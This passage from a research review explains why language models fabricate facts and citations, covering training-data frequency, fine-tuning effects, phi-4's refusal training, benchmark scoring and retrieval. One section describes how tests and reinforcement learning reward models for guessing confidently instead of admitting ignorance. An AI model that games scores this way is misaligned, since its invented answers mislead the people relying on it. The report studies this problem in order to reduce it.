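With only 1,000 statements, 20% is a reasonable estimate but not a guarantee. The earlier bound gives no guarantee for birthdays at any corpus size, because 300 × 1/364 is already 82%.

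Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so no general theorem could prove a much higher minimum error rate, though real models can do worse. The proof assumes error-free training text. If the text contained errors, the model would also learn falsehoods from it, in addition to those it invents.

### Can a model escape the bound?

A model can avoid all false statements by always responding "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues agree, and give the example of a system that answers only from a fixed table and a calculator and abstains from everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated models that have had no training beyond pretraining.

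They reply that ordinary pretraining pushes models towards calibration. Training lowers the average of −log *p* for the real text. If a model gives too little total probability to the answers it rates as likely, scaling up all of those probabilities by the same factor would lower the average, so good training should already have made that adjustment. δ is the slope of the average under such a change, and the slope is zero at a minimum. Pretraining also gives a model few examples of abstaining, because writers rarely break off a sentence to admit that they don't know how it ends.

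Post-training can change this. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam show that its probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala take this as a sign that developers trade some calibration for fewer hallucinations. The theorem therefore supports post-training, although Kalai and colleagues add that common tests make post-training less effective by rewarding guesses.

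The theorem also doesn't explain every invented reference. Kalai and Vempala argue that even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, on a university website and in several indexes. If each reference appears several times in the training data, there is no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent one. They suggest that models may instead lack the capacity to store so many facts of so many kinds.

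### Models trained on a knowledge graph

The theorem does not cover facts that are in a model's corpus, and the model's capacity matters most for these. With ordinary text, it is hard to know whether a model never saw a fact, saw it and failed to learn it, or learned a false version. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind avoided this problem by training models from scratch on entries from Google's Knowledge Graph. This database stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "track" and the name of a song.

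The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion weights. The two main training sets contained about 6.5 million and 65 million facts. To test a model, the team gave it a subject and a relation and had it complete the object. The team counted an answer as a hallucination if the database listed no such object for that subject and relation. This is close to a pure measure of fabrication, because the training data contained no wrong answers to copy.

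The largest model, after the longest training on the smaller set, still hallucinated about 5% of the time on facts it had seen. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced this to about 1.5%, but the model also gave fewer of the correct answers. Many questions have several, such as who wrote a paper. On facts outside the training set, every model hallucinated at least half the time.

Larger models hallucinated less about facts they had seen in training than smaller models trained on the same data. More passes through the data also reduced hallucination, but models needed 20 or more to get close to their lowest rate. Developers usually make only one or a few passes, and Galactica was trained for about four and a quarter. The best models were also about ten times larger than earlier research had recommended for that amount of training text. After many passes, however, models tended to get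 worse at answering questions about facts they had not seen.

Hron and colleagues also found that training on more facts raised the hallucination rate when model size and the number of passes over the data were fixed, because there was more to memorize and learning one fact rarely helped with another. Ordinary text repeats facts in different words, which they think explains why larger text corpora usually improve models.

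These results come from small models trained on unusually bare data, so the percentages don't apply to a modern chatbot. The models also had no option to abstain. But the experiment shows that models can fabricate even when their training data contains no false text, which the study of planted medical misinformation did not settle.

The researchers also trained separate models to detect the hallucinations. The larger and better trained the original model was, the harder its few remaining hallucinations were to detect.

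### How often a fact appears

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied repetition in ordinary text. For each of a set of trivia questions, they counted the documents in several training corpora that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born.

Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents in the training corpus. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. These counts are rough. Of the 300 documents the team read, a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

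Two checks suggest that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. When people answered one set of questions with the source text in front of them, they did best on those with few relevant documents. The team also retrained a model with 4.8 billion weights after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model had rarely answered them correctly either.

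Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. The team extended the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. This estimate is a poor forecast for today's models because it goes far beyond the data and assumes that only size would change. However, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) confirm in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that models are still weak on rare facts.

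Kandpal and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results show where a model lacks knowledge but not how often it fabricates an answer. Galactica's citation counts suggest that rarity affects both knowledge and fabrication.

### Does a narrower corpus make facts more frequent?

These results are a reason to train on a single field, but also to be careful about what to leave out. None of the teams compared a scientific corpus with a general one, so what follows is an inference from their findings.

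Narrowing a corpus could reduce fabrication in two ways. A model of a given size would have fewer unrelated facts to store, and the knowledge-graph models hallucinated less when they had fewer facts to learn. A developer with a fixed budget could also make more passes through the remaining text. BioMedLM's lead over GPT-Neo is consistent with this.

But filtering can only remove statements of a fact, and the statements it removes may be useful repetitions. Suppose that a general corpus contains 1,000 statements about a field, 600 in papers and 400 on web pages. In this corpus, 200 facts appear once, all in papers, and another 100 appear twice, once in a paper and once on a web page. If a developer keeps only the papers, those 100 facts also appear only once, while facts with more mentions still appear at least twice.

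| | Papers and web pages | Papers only |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about the field | 1,000 | 600 |
| Facts that appear only once | 200 | 300 |
| Singleton rate | 20% | 50% |

The new corpus may well contain fewer errors, but its singleton rate is two and a half times as high. Extra passes would help the model memorize the 300 rare facts, but it would see each fact in the same wording every time.

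References may be especially vulnerable to this. The CVs, university websites and indexes that Kalai and Vempala mention are web pages. Galactica's corpus contained very few web pages, and it included most papers only as abstracts, which have no reference lists. Galactica's developers may therefore have made references rarer while making the text cleaner. Confirming this would require counting how often each paper's title appears in both kinds of corpus.

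Unlike filtering, adding papers can increase the number of times a rare fact appears. But more text of the same kind may mostly repeat facts that are already common. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five general corpora and found very similar rankings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Papers may have the same bias towards popular subjects. A developer who collected every paper on depression and on body dysmorphic disorder would still have far more about depression.

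### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

A developer might try to fill such gaps by fine-tuning a model on true statements about obscure subjects. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the side effects in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a pretrained-only version of Google's PaLM 2 on short questions about people, places and works, all with correct answers.

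First they had to find out which answers the model could already produce. They put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the most probable answer and 16 random samples at a temperature of 0.5. This gave four categories:

- **Well known** (24% of questions): the most probable answer was right with all ten sets.
- **Partly known** (23%): it was right with some sets but not others.
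- **Weakly known** (17%): it was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- **Unknown** (36%): no answer was ever right.

The team then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It tested the models on other questions, so a model could answer only from what it had learned in pretraining. The next table compares accuracy at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes, with accuracy after 50 passes, when the model had learned all its fine-tuning examples.

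| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, best point | All, after 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Partly known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The damage is clearest in the last row, where the model got 44% of the questions about well-known facts wrong after memorizing a set of new facts, all of them true. Before fine-tuning, it had answered those same questions correctly with every set of examples.

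Unknown facts did little harm until the model learned them, and it learned them much more slowly than known facts. At the best stopping point, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from mixed sets made almost no difference at that point but a large difference after 50 passes.

A simple formula describes the trade-off well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *k* − 8.3 × *u*

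Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole fine-tuning set. In a set with equal numbers of both, learning all the unknown facts should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The measured drop between the best stopping point and the end of training was similar, from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy could also fall on other types of question. For example, fine-tuning on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

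The team also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Multiplying these figures shows what happened overall:

| | Original answers | "I don't know" for unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Wrong | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| Declined | 0% | 41.3% |

The change lowered the share of correct answers by about 7 points and the share of wrong answers by about 35 points. Further training also caused no more loss of accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer.

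This is strong evidence that fine-tuning on true facts can cause a model to give false answers, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, with short questions and answers. They acknowledge that long answers would need a separate test. They also fine-tuned on isolated facts, while continued pretraining on papers repeats many facts in varied contexts. Their result suggests one possible reason why some scientific models did worse than their base models on references, but does not show that it was the cause.

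### Why obscure facts do more harm than famous ones

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found a similar effect in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, even with facts that the model had already seen. In their simulation, they pretrained a small model on every fact, but some facts appeared far more often than others. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about either the most common or the rarest subjects. The version fine-tuned on common subjects was about 10% more accurate. The gap shrank when pretraining lasted longer or covered subjects more evenly.

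They explain this with a shortcut. When a question asks for someone's occupation, a model can use what it has learned about that person, or it can ignore the name and produce a common occupation such as "actor". Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction, so it determines which of the two happens. For a simplified model with a single layer, the team defines how strongly a fact is stored, or its salience, as:

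*S* = *φ*(answer)ᵀ *W φ*(subject)

Each *φ* is a list of numbers that represents a token, and *W* is a table of learned weights. A high *S* means the name alone points strongly to the right answer. The model can give a wrong answer when its attention to the name falls below a constant divided by *S*, so weakly stored facts (those with a low *S*) fail first.

Fine-tuning on an obscure person can shift the model's attention from the name to the wording of the question, because the name contributes little to the right answer. Every other question of the same type has the same wording, so the shift also affects answers about people whose occupations the model had already learned well. Fine-tuning on famous people shifts attention toward the name.

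To test this in a real model, the team fine-tuned Llama 7B on questions with only three answers: USA, soccer and actor. They trained one version on well-known subjects and the other on obscure ones, with the same mix of questions and answers. They then tested both on questions with different answers, so repeating the three from fine-tuning would not help.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.1% |
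| Obscure subjects | 37.4% |
| Well-known subjects | 44.5% |

The version fine-tuned on obscure subjects gave less attention to names, as the theory predicts. It did worse than the version fine-tuned on famous ones but still much better than the original model, because fine-tuning on either set taught it how to answer such questions. On larger sets of questions, training on a random half of the examples worked almost as well as training on the most popular half, so a developer may not need to remove every obscure fact.

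An earlier Google paper, *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran, 2023), also found that fine-tuning on facts can do more harm than good. Blending models improved the results, as did mixing the original pretraining task into the fine-tuning, which is similar to SciLitLLM's use of general text.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend training on the most popular facts, while Gekhman's team got its best results with facts that the model only partly knew. These findings may differ less than they seem to, because the more popular half of a dataset probably includes many partly known facts.

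Later work has supported the general finding and examined its cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews experiments in which the answers from newly learned facts became more probable even in unrelated contexts. It also describes a finding that suggests why the "I don't know" labels worked. When a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, its response resembles the ones it learned to give for unfamiliar examples. If those were specific answers, it produces another specific answer.

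### Does more accurate fine-tuning text give more accurate output?

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested models on writing several sentences at a time, rather than on short questions. The models wrote biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The researchers fine-tuned three general models, each with about 7 billion weights, on either reference text from Wikipedia or text the model had written itself.

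They split the model-written text into single claims and removed the doubtful ones. To find these, they either checked each claim against the Wikipedia article or used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether a claim is true. If no claims were left, they made the training example a refusal. They kept the number of claims per example equal across the methods because shorter texts tend to contain a smaller share of errors.

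This table gives the share of claims in new medical definitions that the matching Wikipedia articles supported.

| Fine-tuning text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 43.6% | 33.2% |
| Wikipedia | 56.8% | 44.1% | 48.9% |
| Model's own, claims removed at random | 41.1% | 47.9% | 41.2% |
| Model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 60.9% | 54.6% | 57.9% |
| Model's own, filtered by the probe | 68.8% | 60.7% | 65.1% |

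The probe gave the best results for every model, even though the text it selected contained more errors than the text checked against Wikipedia. This result is more convincing because the program that checked claims during filtering also scored the final answers, which should have favored the models trained on text it had filtered.

The researchers suggest that Wikipedia contains claims the models do not know, and that training on them encourages the models to make claims about unfamiliar subjects. Using the probe to remove such claims from the Wikipedia text raised all three medical scores by about 6 to 11 points.

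Accurate text did help with medical terms, where training on Wikipedia text clearly improved two of the models and hardly changed Gemma. In two of three cases, it also worked better than training on the model's own text with claims removed at random. The results were much worse for plot summaries, where the share of supported claims fell from 47.4% to 25.8% for Llama 2 and from 28.7% to 21.4% for Gemma. A developer who tested only one subject could easily be misled about reference text in general.

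Fine-tuning also made the answers much shorter. Before fine-tuning, Mistral made about 66 claims per medical definition, roughly 23 of them supported. After training on Wikipedia, it made about 9, roughly 5 of them supported, and refused 10.5% of requests. The shorter answers left out most of the supported claims along with most of the unsupported ones. Length probably explains part of the improvement, but the comparison with randomly removed claims shows that it does not explain all of it.

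Fine-tuning on a model's own knowledge also cannot supply facts the model lacks. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* predicts that the method would produce mostly refusals in an unfamiliar field. The method might have stopped BioGPT from misdescribing an obscure compound such as CP-673451, but it could not have taught it what the compound does.

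## The phi models: textbook-quality data and learning to decline

Microsoft took the idea of clean text further with its phi models. Galactica's developers had selected existing papers, whereas the phi team selected web pages for their educational value and had other language models write new text in the style of textbooks and exercises. For phi-4, released in December 2024, the team also trained the model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. This training came only after pretraining, so comparing results from before and after it helps separate the effect of the text from the effect of learning to abstain.

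### From phi-1 to phi-4

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) introduced phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion weights that writes code. Microsoft trained it for about eight passes over 7 billion tokens of filtered web text and lessons generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then fine-tuned it on exercises. Code was a convenient place to start because anyone can test a program by running it, and writing one requires few facts about the world.

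Later versions covered general subjects. Li and colleagues, who built one of them almost entirely from synthetic text, credited the absence of web data with reducing its faults. By the time of phi-4, the team had gone back to using some web text. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe a model with 14 billion weights, trained on about 10 trillion tokens from these sources:

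| Source | Share of training tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 13.8 |
| Code | 20% | 2.4 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.2 |
| Web pages rewritten by a model | 15% | 5.2 |
| Academic papers, licensed books and similar | 10% | 1.7 |

Abdin and colleagues made the synthetic text by selecting passages from web pages, books and code and having models turn them into exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks. A model then criticized and revised the drafts. Where possible, the team checked the results, for example by running the code. Many of the questions it collected from websites lacked accurate solutions, so it substituted generated answers and used majority voting to make them more reliable. The team found that even minor errors in the source passages could badly damage the text made from them.

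These checks come much closer to testing whether statements are true than Galactica's filters, which mostly selected text by subject and venue. If clean text were enough to prevent fabrication, phi-4 should have been a good candidate to show it.

### Strong reasoning, weak recall

The next table compares phi-4 with its predecessor, a general model of the same size, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, phi-4's teacher model. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MATH is the set of competition problems used to test Minerva.

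| | phi-3 (14 billion weights) | phi-4 (14 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 31.2% | 56.1% | 42.9% | 50.6% |
| MATH | 44.6% | 80.4% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| SimpleQA | 7.6% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 39.4% |

Phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on the two reasoning tests. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain this, since phi-4 also beat GPT-4o on mathematics contests held after its training data was collected. But on SimpleQA, GPT-4o gave 13 times as many right answers as phi-4. A typical SimpleQA question is how many more votes one candidate won than another in a 1906 by-election in Bodmin, England. Few textbooks would mention that, and a model can't work it out by reasoning.

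Microsoft built the later Phi-4-reasoning models to reason even better. It reports that they outperformed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all but two of the tasks it tested. It also reports that one of them, with voting over many solutions, did better on a mathematics contest than its teacher model, OpenAI's o3-mini, did in a single attempt.

phi-4's low SimpleQA score partly reflects its training to decline, so it doesn't show that the model learned fewer facts than phi-3. When the team compared the two before post-training on another trivia test, TriviaQA, phi-4 was only 0.7 points behind.

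A separate experiment gives better evidence about the effect of the training text. Abdin and colleagues trained models with 13 billion weights without any ordinary web pages and compared them with phi-3, which was trained on both web and synthetic text. The figures are differences from phi-3 in percentage points.

| Training text | MATH | HumanEval (code) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | +4.9 | +12.1 | −14.8 |
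| Half synthetic, half rewritten web pages | +8.1 | +13.3 | −7.7 |

The team adds that models trained only on synthetic text hallucinated more, although it gives no figures. Li and colleagues had hoped that leaving out the web would do nearly the opposite. The result fits the earlier argument that filtering can make rare facts rarer, since accurate exercises can still leave out most of what the web says about minor politicians and places. Rewriting web pages preserved some of those facts, which may be why the second model lost only half as much. The new models were also trained on each source more than 20 times, so the type of data may not explain the whole difference.

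In shorter trial runs, a model trained on more ordinary web text scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA than one trained on phi-4's final data mixture, and their averages over eight tests were the same. The team kept some web text in phi-4 for the factual knowledge it provides.

### Teaching phi-4 to decline

Without further training, phi-4 almost never admitted ignorance. Asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player, it would invent a plausible name, which Abdin and colleagues compare to an improv performer who has to accept every prompt. They had deliberately used pretraining to fit in as much information as possible and left the model's limits for post-training. The refusal examples took five steps to build:

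1. The team started with trivia questions, such as those in TriviaQA, and had phi-4 answer each one several times to estimate how often it was right.
2. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer to each question and a refusal, in which the model would say that it didn't know.
3. GPT-4o also turned each question into a similar one that nobody could answer. For example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" could become a question about an unknown Edgar Greenwood. It then wrote a refusal for that question too.
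4. For ordinary fine-tuning, the team paired a question with the correct answer if phi-4 was usually right and with the refusal if it was usually wrong. It paired every unanswerable question with a refusal.
5. For a further stage, the team made pairs of a better and a worse response. A correct answer ranked above a refusal if phi-4 sometimes got the question right, and a refusal ranked above a wrong answer if phi-4 sometimes got it wrong.

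The last step uses direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model's weights to make the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The team used only the first five tokens of each response, which is usually enough to tell a refusal from an attempt. For a question that phi-4 sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, the two rules together rank a correct answer first, then a refusal, then a wrong answer. A fixed rule to refuse hard questions would have lost the correct answers phi-4 sometimes gave.

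SimpleQA is a suitable test of the result because it grades declined answers separately. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that a wrong answer counts as wrong even if the model hedges it with "I am not totally sure". OSS Report's *phi 4* gives the shares of wrong and declined answers, and the rest are right.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6.8% | 3.1% |
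| Wrong | 90.0% | 15.8% |
| Declined | 3.2% | 81.1% |
| Error rate | 90.0% | 15.8% |
| Hallucination rate | 90.0/93.2 = 97% | 15.8/96.9 = 16% |

Both columns show a model with the same pretraining text. Despite the effort spent on that text, phi-4 still guessed at almost everything after pretraining. Post-training then removed more than four fifths of the wrong answers. It can't have done so by supplying the missing facts, because the share of right answers also fell. Post-training also included mathematics, code and conversation, but none of these gives a model an obvious reason to decline trivia. Examples about hallucination and safety made up only 1% to 5% of the data in the preference stages.

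After the training, phi-4 was still wrong on 84% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted, compared with 93% before. The training cut the number of wrong answers by 82%, but it also cut the number of right answers by 54%, so phi-4 had learned to some extent, but not well, to decline the questions it would get wrong.

Phi-4's training to decline may also generalize less well than the SimpleQA figures suggest, because the refusal examples were short trivia questions much like those in the test. Abdin and colleagues report that phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when asked about a person with a plausible name, even though questions like the one about Edgar Greenwood were designed to prevent this.

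### Familiar names and default refusals

To learn when to decline, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a sign using sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that break a model's internal activity into many patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features respond when a model recognizes an athlete or film it can recall facts about, and others respond when it doesn't.

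The researchers found these features in a model before it had any chat training. Changing the strength of the features in the chat version also changed its tendency to refuse. They suggest that chat training reused a mechanism that pretraining had produced. If phi-4 has a similar mechanism, that could explain why a small share of refusal examples had such a large effect.

The features also disrupt the attention that normally carries facts about a person or thing to the position where the model writes its answer. Ghosal and colleagues had also pointed to attention, proposing that fine-tuning on obscure facts does harm by weakening attention to names.

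*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a fuller version of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when someone asks a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known" features, which suppress the refusal and let the model answer. An unfamiliar name leaves the refusal in place. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, the model claimed that he played chess.

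This can also go wrong without any intervention, because a model can recognize a name without knowing the answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The researchers' explanation is that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers. The opposite failure is a needless refusal, in which the model has the fact but doesn't recognize the name.

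If other models work this way, requests for references are especially risky, because they often involve a well-known researcher or subject that the model recognizes easily but require a specific title that it may never have learned. This is an inference from a few examples, and other models may have different circuits.

### Why a guess pays

Training a model to decline usually lowers its score on standard tests. Before post-training, phi-4 did better on SimpleQA than the Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Afterwards it did worse, and Abdin and colleagues write that they accepted the lower score to get better behavior.

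Kalai and colleagues argue that this conflict is a main reason fabrication persists. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and takes away *k* points for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect this from a guess:

expected score = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Guessing pays when this is above zero, which is when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*).

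| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guess only if the chance of being right is above | Expected score of a guess that is 30% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

Most tests use the scoring in the first row, which doesn't penalize wrong guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, among others, as widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers creates the same incentive to guess, and it directly changes the model's weights.

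Penalizing mistakes in tests is an old idea. The American school mathematics contests on which phi-4 was tested give 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and none for a wrong answer. With five options, a blind guess earns 1.2 points on average, so a student with no idea of the answer does better to leave the question blank.

Kalai and colleagues want developers of the leading tests to change their scoring in this way. They doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help while the leading ones still reward guessing. Post-training would have raised phi-4's score per 100 SimpleQA questions from −83 to −13 if one point were deducted for each wrong answer, but under the usual scoring it lowered the score from 7 to 3.

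The F1 score, a common way to summarize SimpleQA results, can also hide the improvement. It combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. Abdin and colleagues compare a model that gets 6% right and 94% wrong with one that gets 3% right, 3% wrong and declines the rest. The first scores 6% and the second about 5.7%, even though the second gives only 3 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 94 for the first.

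Testers sometimes have good reason to encourage guessing. In *SimpleQA Verified*, its version of the test, the research organization Epoch AI tells models that there is no penalty for being wrong and that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know". This makes it fairer to compare how much cautious and bold models know, but the results can't show how the models behave when they are free to decline.

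Scoring is probably not the whole explanation, either. Changing a test's rules helps only if developers train their models to act on them. In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues tell every model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than a wrong answer, but many still guess.

### AA-Omniscience in late 2026

The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience as a closed-book test. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and another model grades the answers. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, the right answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partly right and "28.0" as wrong.

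In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version that omits questions most models could already answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a model of similar standing.

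The rate leaves out every question that a model answers correctly, so it doesn't show that Argon has stored far more knowledge than Astra. Earlier in 2026, the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which can't have stored much knowledge in its roughly 1 billion weights. It must have declined nearly every question that it couldn't answer.

The model with the most right answers shows the other side. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%, even higher than Astra's. Carbon's net score was 54, and this equation gives its share of right answers, *r*:

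*r* − 0.11 × (1 − *r*) = 0.54, so *r* ≈ 0.59

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable knew more of the answers, yet it also gave more than four times as many wrong ones.

Changes between model versions also suggest that the hallucination rate depends heavily on post-training. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. But Artificial Analysis recorded almost the same accuracy for both, 56% for the older model and 55% for the newer one. OpenAI's models changed similarly in September 2026, when the rate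 fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose by only 4 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the newer models had mainly learned more facts, their accuracy would have risen more.

The same explanation fits an older model, the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. In the 2025 results, Jackson and colleagues put it among the models with less knowledge but lower hallucination rates, and it outscored several newer models with greater general ability. Meta had trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they consistently got wrong.

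### The cost of declining too often

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored a net 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall index of model ability, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. A model that always declines would earn 5 points out of 15, while one that always guesses would need to answer more than half of the questions correctly to earn more.

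Gemini 4 Argon is far from that extreme, but it probably gives up some correct answers to keep its hallucination rate low. It was not among the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that means it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and declined, or answered only in part, at least half of the test. Only a version of the test that makes it guess could show how many of those questions it could have got right.

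Phi-4 benefited from this trade. Post-training removed about 20 wrong answers for every right answer it lost, and some of the lost answers had been lucky guesses. Training with Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" labels removed only about five wrong answers for each right one lost, because their model had known more of the answers to begin with. In general, a model that knows more has more right answers to lose by being too cautious.

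The best level of caution also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave about 9 fewer right answers than Fable but about 17 fewer wrong ones, so it is better when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That is usually true for a drug dose or a citation, but someone brainstorming names for a character might prefer Fable's guesses.

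Refusing to answer is less of a drawback when another source can supply the answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate may be particularly suitable for systems with external tools, because a model that can detect when it lacks an answer can also determine when to look one up.

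## Retrieval: giving the model the papers when it answers

With retrieval, a model can read a fact in a supplied passage instead of recalling it. Its weights stay the same, so the effect is easy to test. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* tested GPT-4o on 130 neurology questions, four times each, and compared the answers with professional guidelines. Without documents, it was right 60% of the time, wrong 12%, and inaccurate in some way the rest of the time. With guideline documents supplied, it was right 87% of the time and wrong 4%.

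The documents almost certainly caused the improvement, because nothing else about the model changed. But the search was unusually easy, because the system only had to search a small collection that contained the answers. A different model with web search got 67% right and 11% wrong. Searching the whole scientific literature is closer to searching the web, which is harder than searching a small collection.

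### From a question to a cited answer

Systems differ in their details, but most follow four steps:

1. Software splits every document into passages. A small neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software stores these in an index.
2. When a question arrives, the network turns it into an embedding too, and the software picks the passages with the closest embeddings. A slower model often then reads the question together with each candidate passage and ranks the candidates again.
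3. The software puts the best few passages into the prompt, each with an identifier.
4. The model writes an answer and adds a passage's identifier after each claim that draws on it.

Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, write the whole process as:

(*y*, *C*) = *G*(*x*, *R*(*x*, *D*))

Here *x* is the question, *D* the document store, *R* the search and *G* the language model. The output is an answer *y* with citations *C*. A good model can therefore still give a bad answer if the store or the search is poor.

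The store may contain retracted papers or lack the right one, for example because it is behind a paywall. Even when the right paper is there, the search may miss it. Agarwal, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review*, gave a system the abstracts of new papers and had it search for related work. The best method's top 100 results included fewer than 10% of the works those papers cited. The other results may still have been useful, since authors choose from many suitable papers, but a model can't draw on a paper that the search didn't find.

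Adding more passages to the prompt helps only up to a point. When Asai and colleagues raised the number from 5 to 10, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave more correct answers. Beyond 10, both its answers and its citations got worse.

In the last step, the model may misread a passage, claim more than it supports, or attach the wrong identifier. It may also make up an identifier, but software can catch that. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a design in which the model writes only a code for each source, so it has no chance to invent a title. An ordinary program checks that the code belongs to a retrieved document and then replaces it with the full reference from the database.

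Galactica's developers saw part of this effect when they switched from titles to codes and got far fewer invented answers. Checking each code against the retrieved documents removes the rest. But the database has to be sound. If it lists works merely because other papers cite them, it could include the invented references that Zhao and colleagues found in published papers.

### OpenScholar

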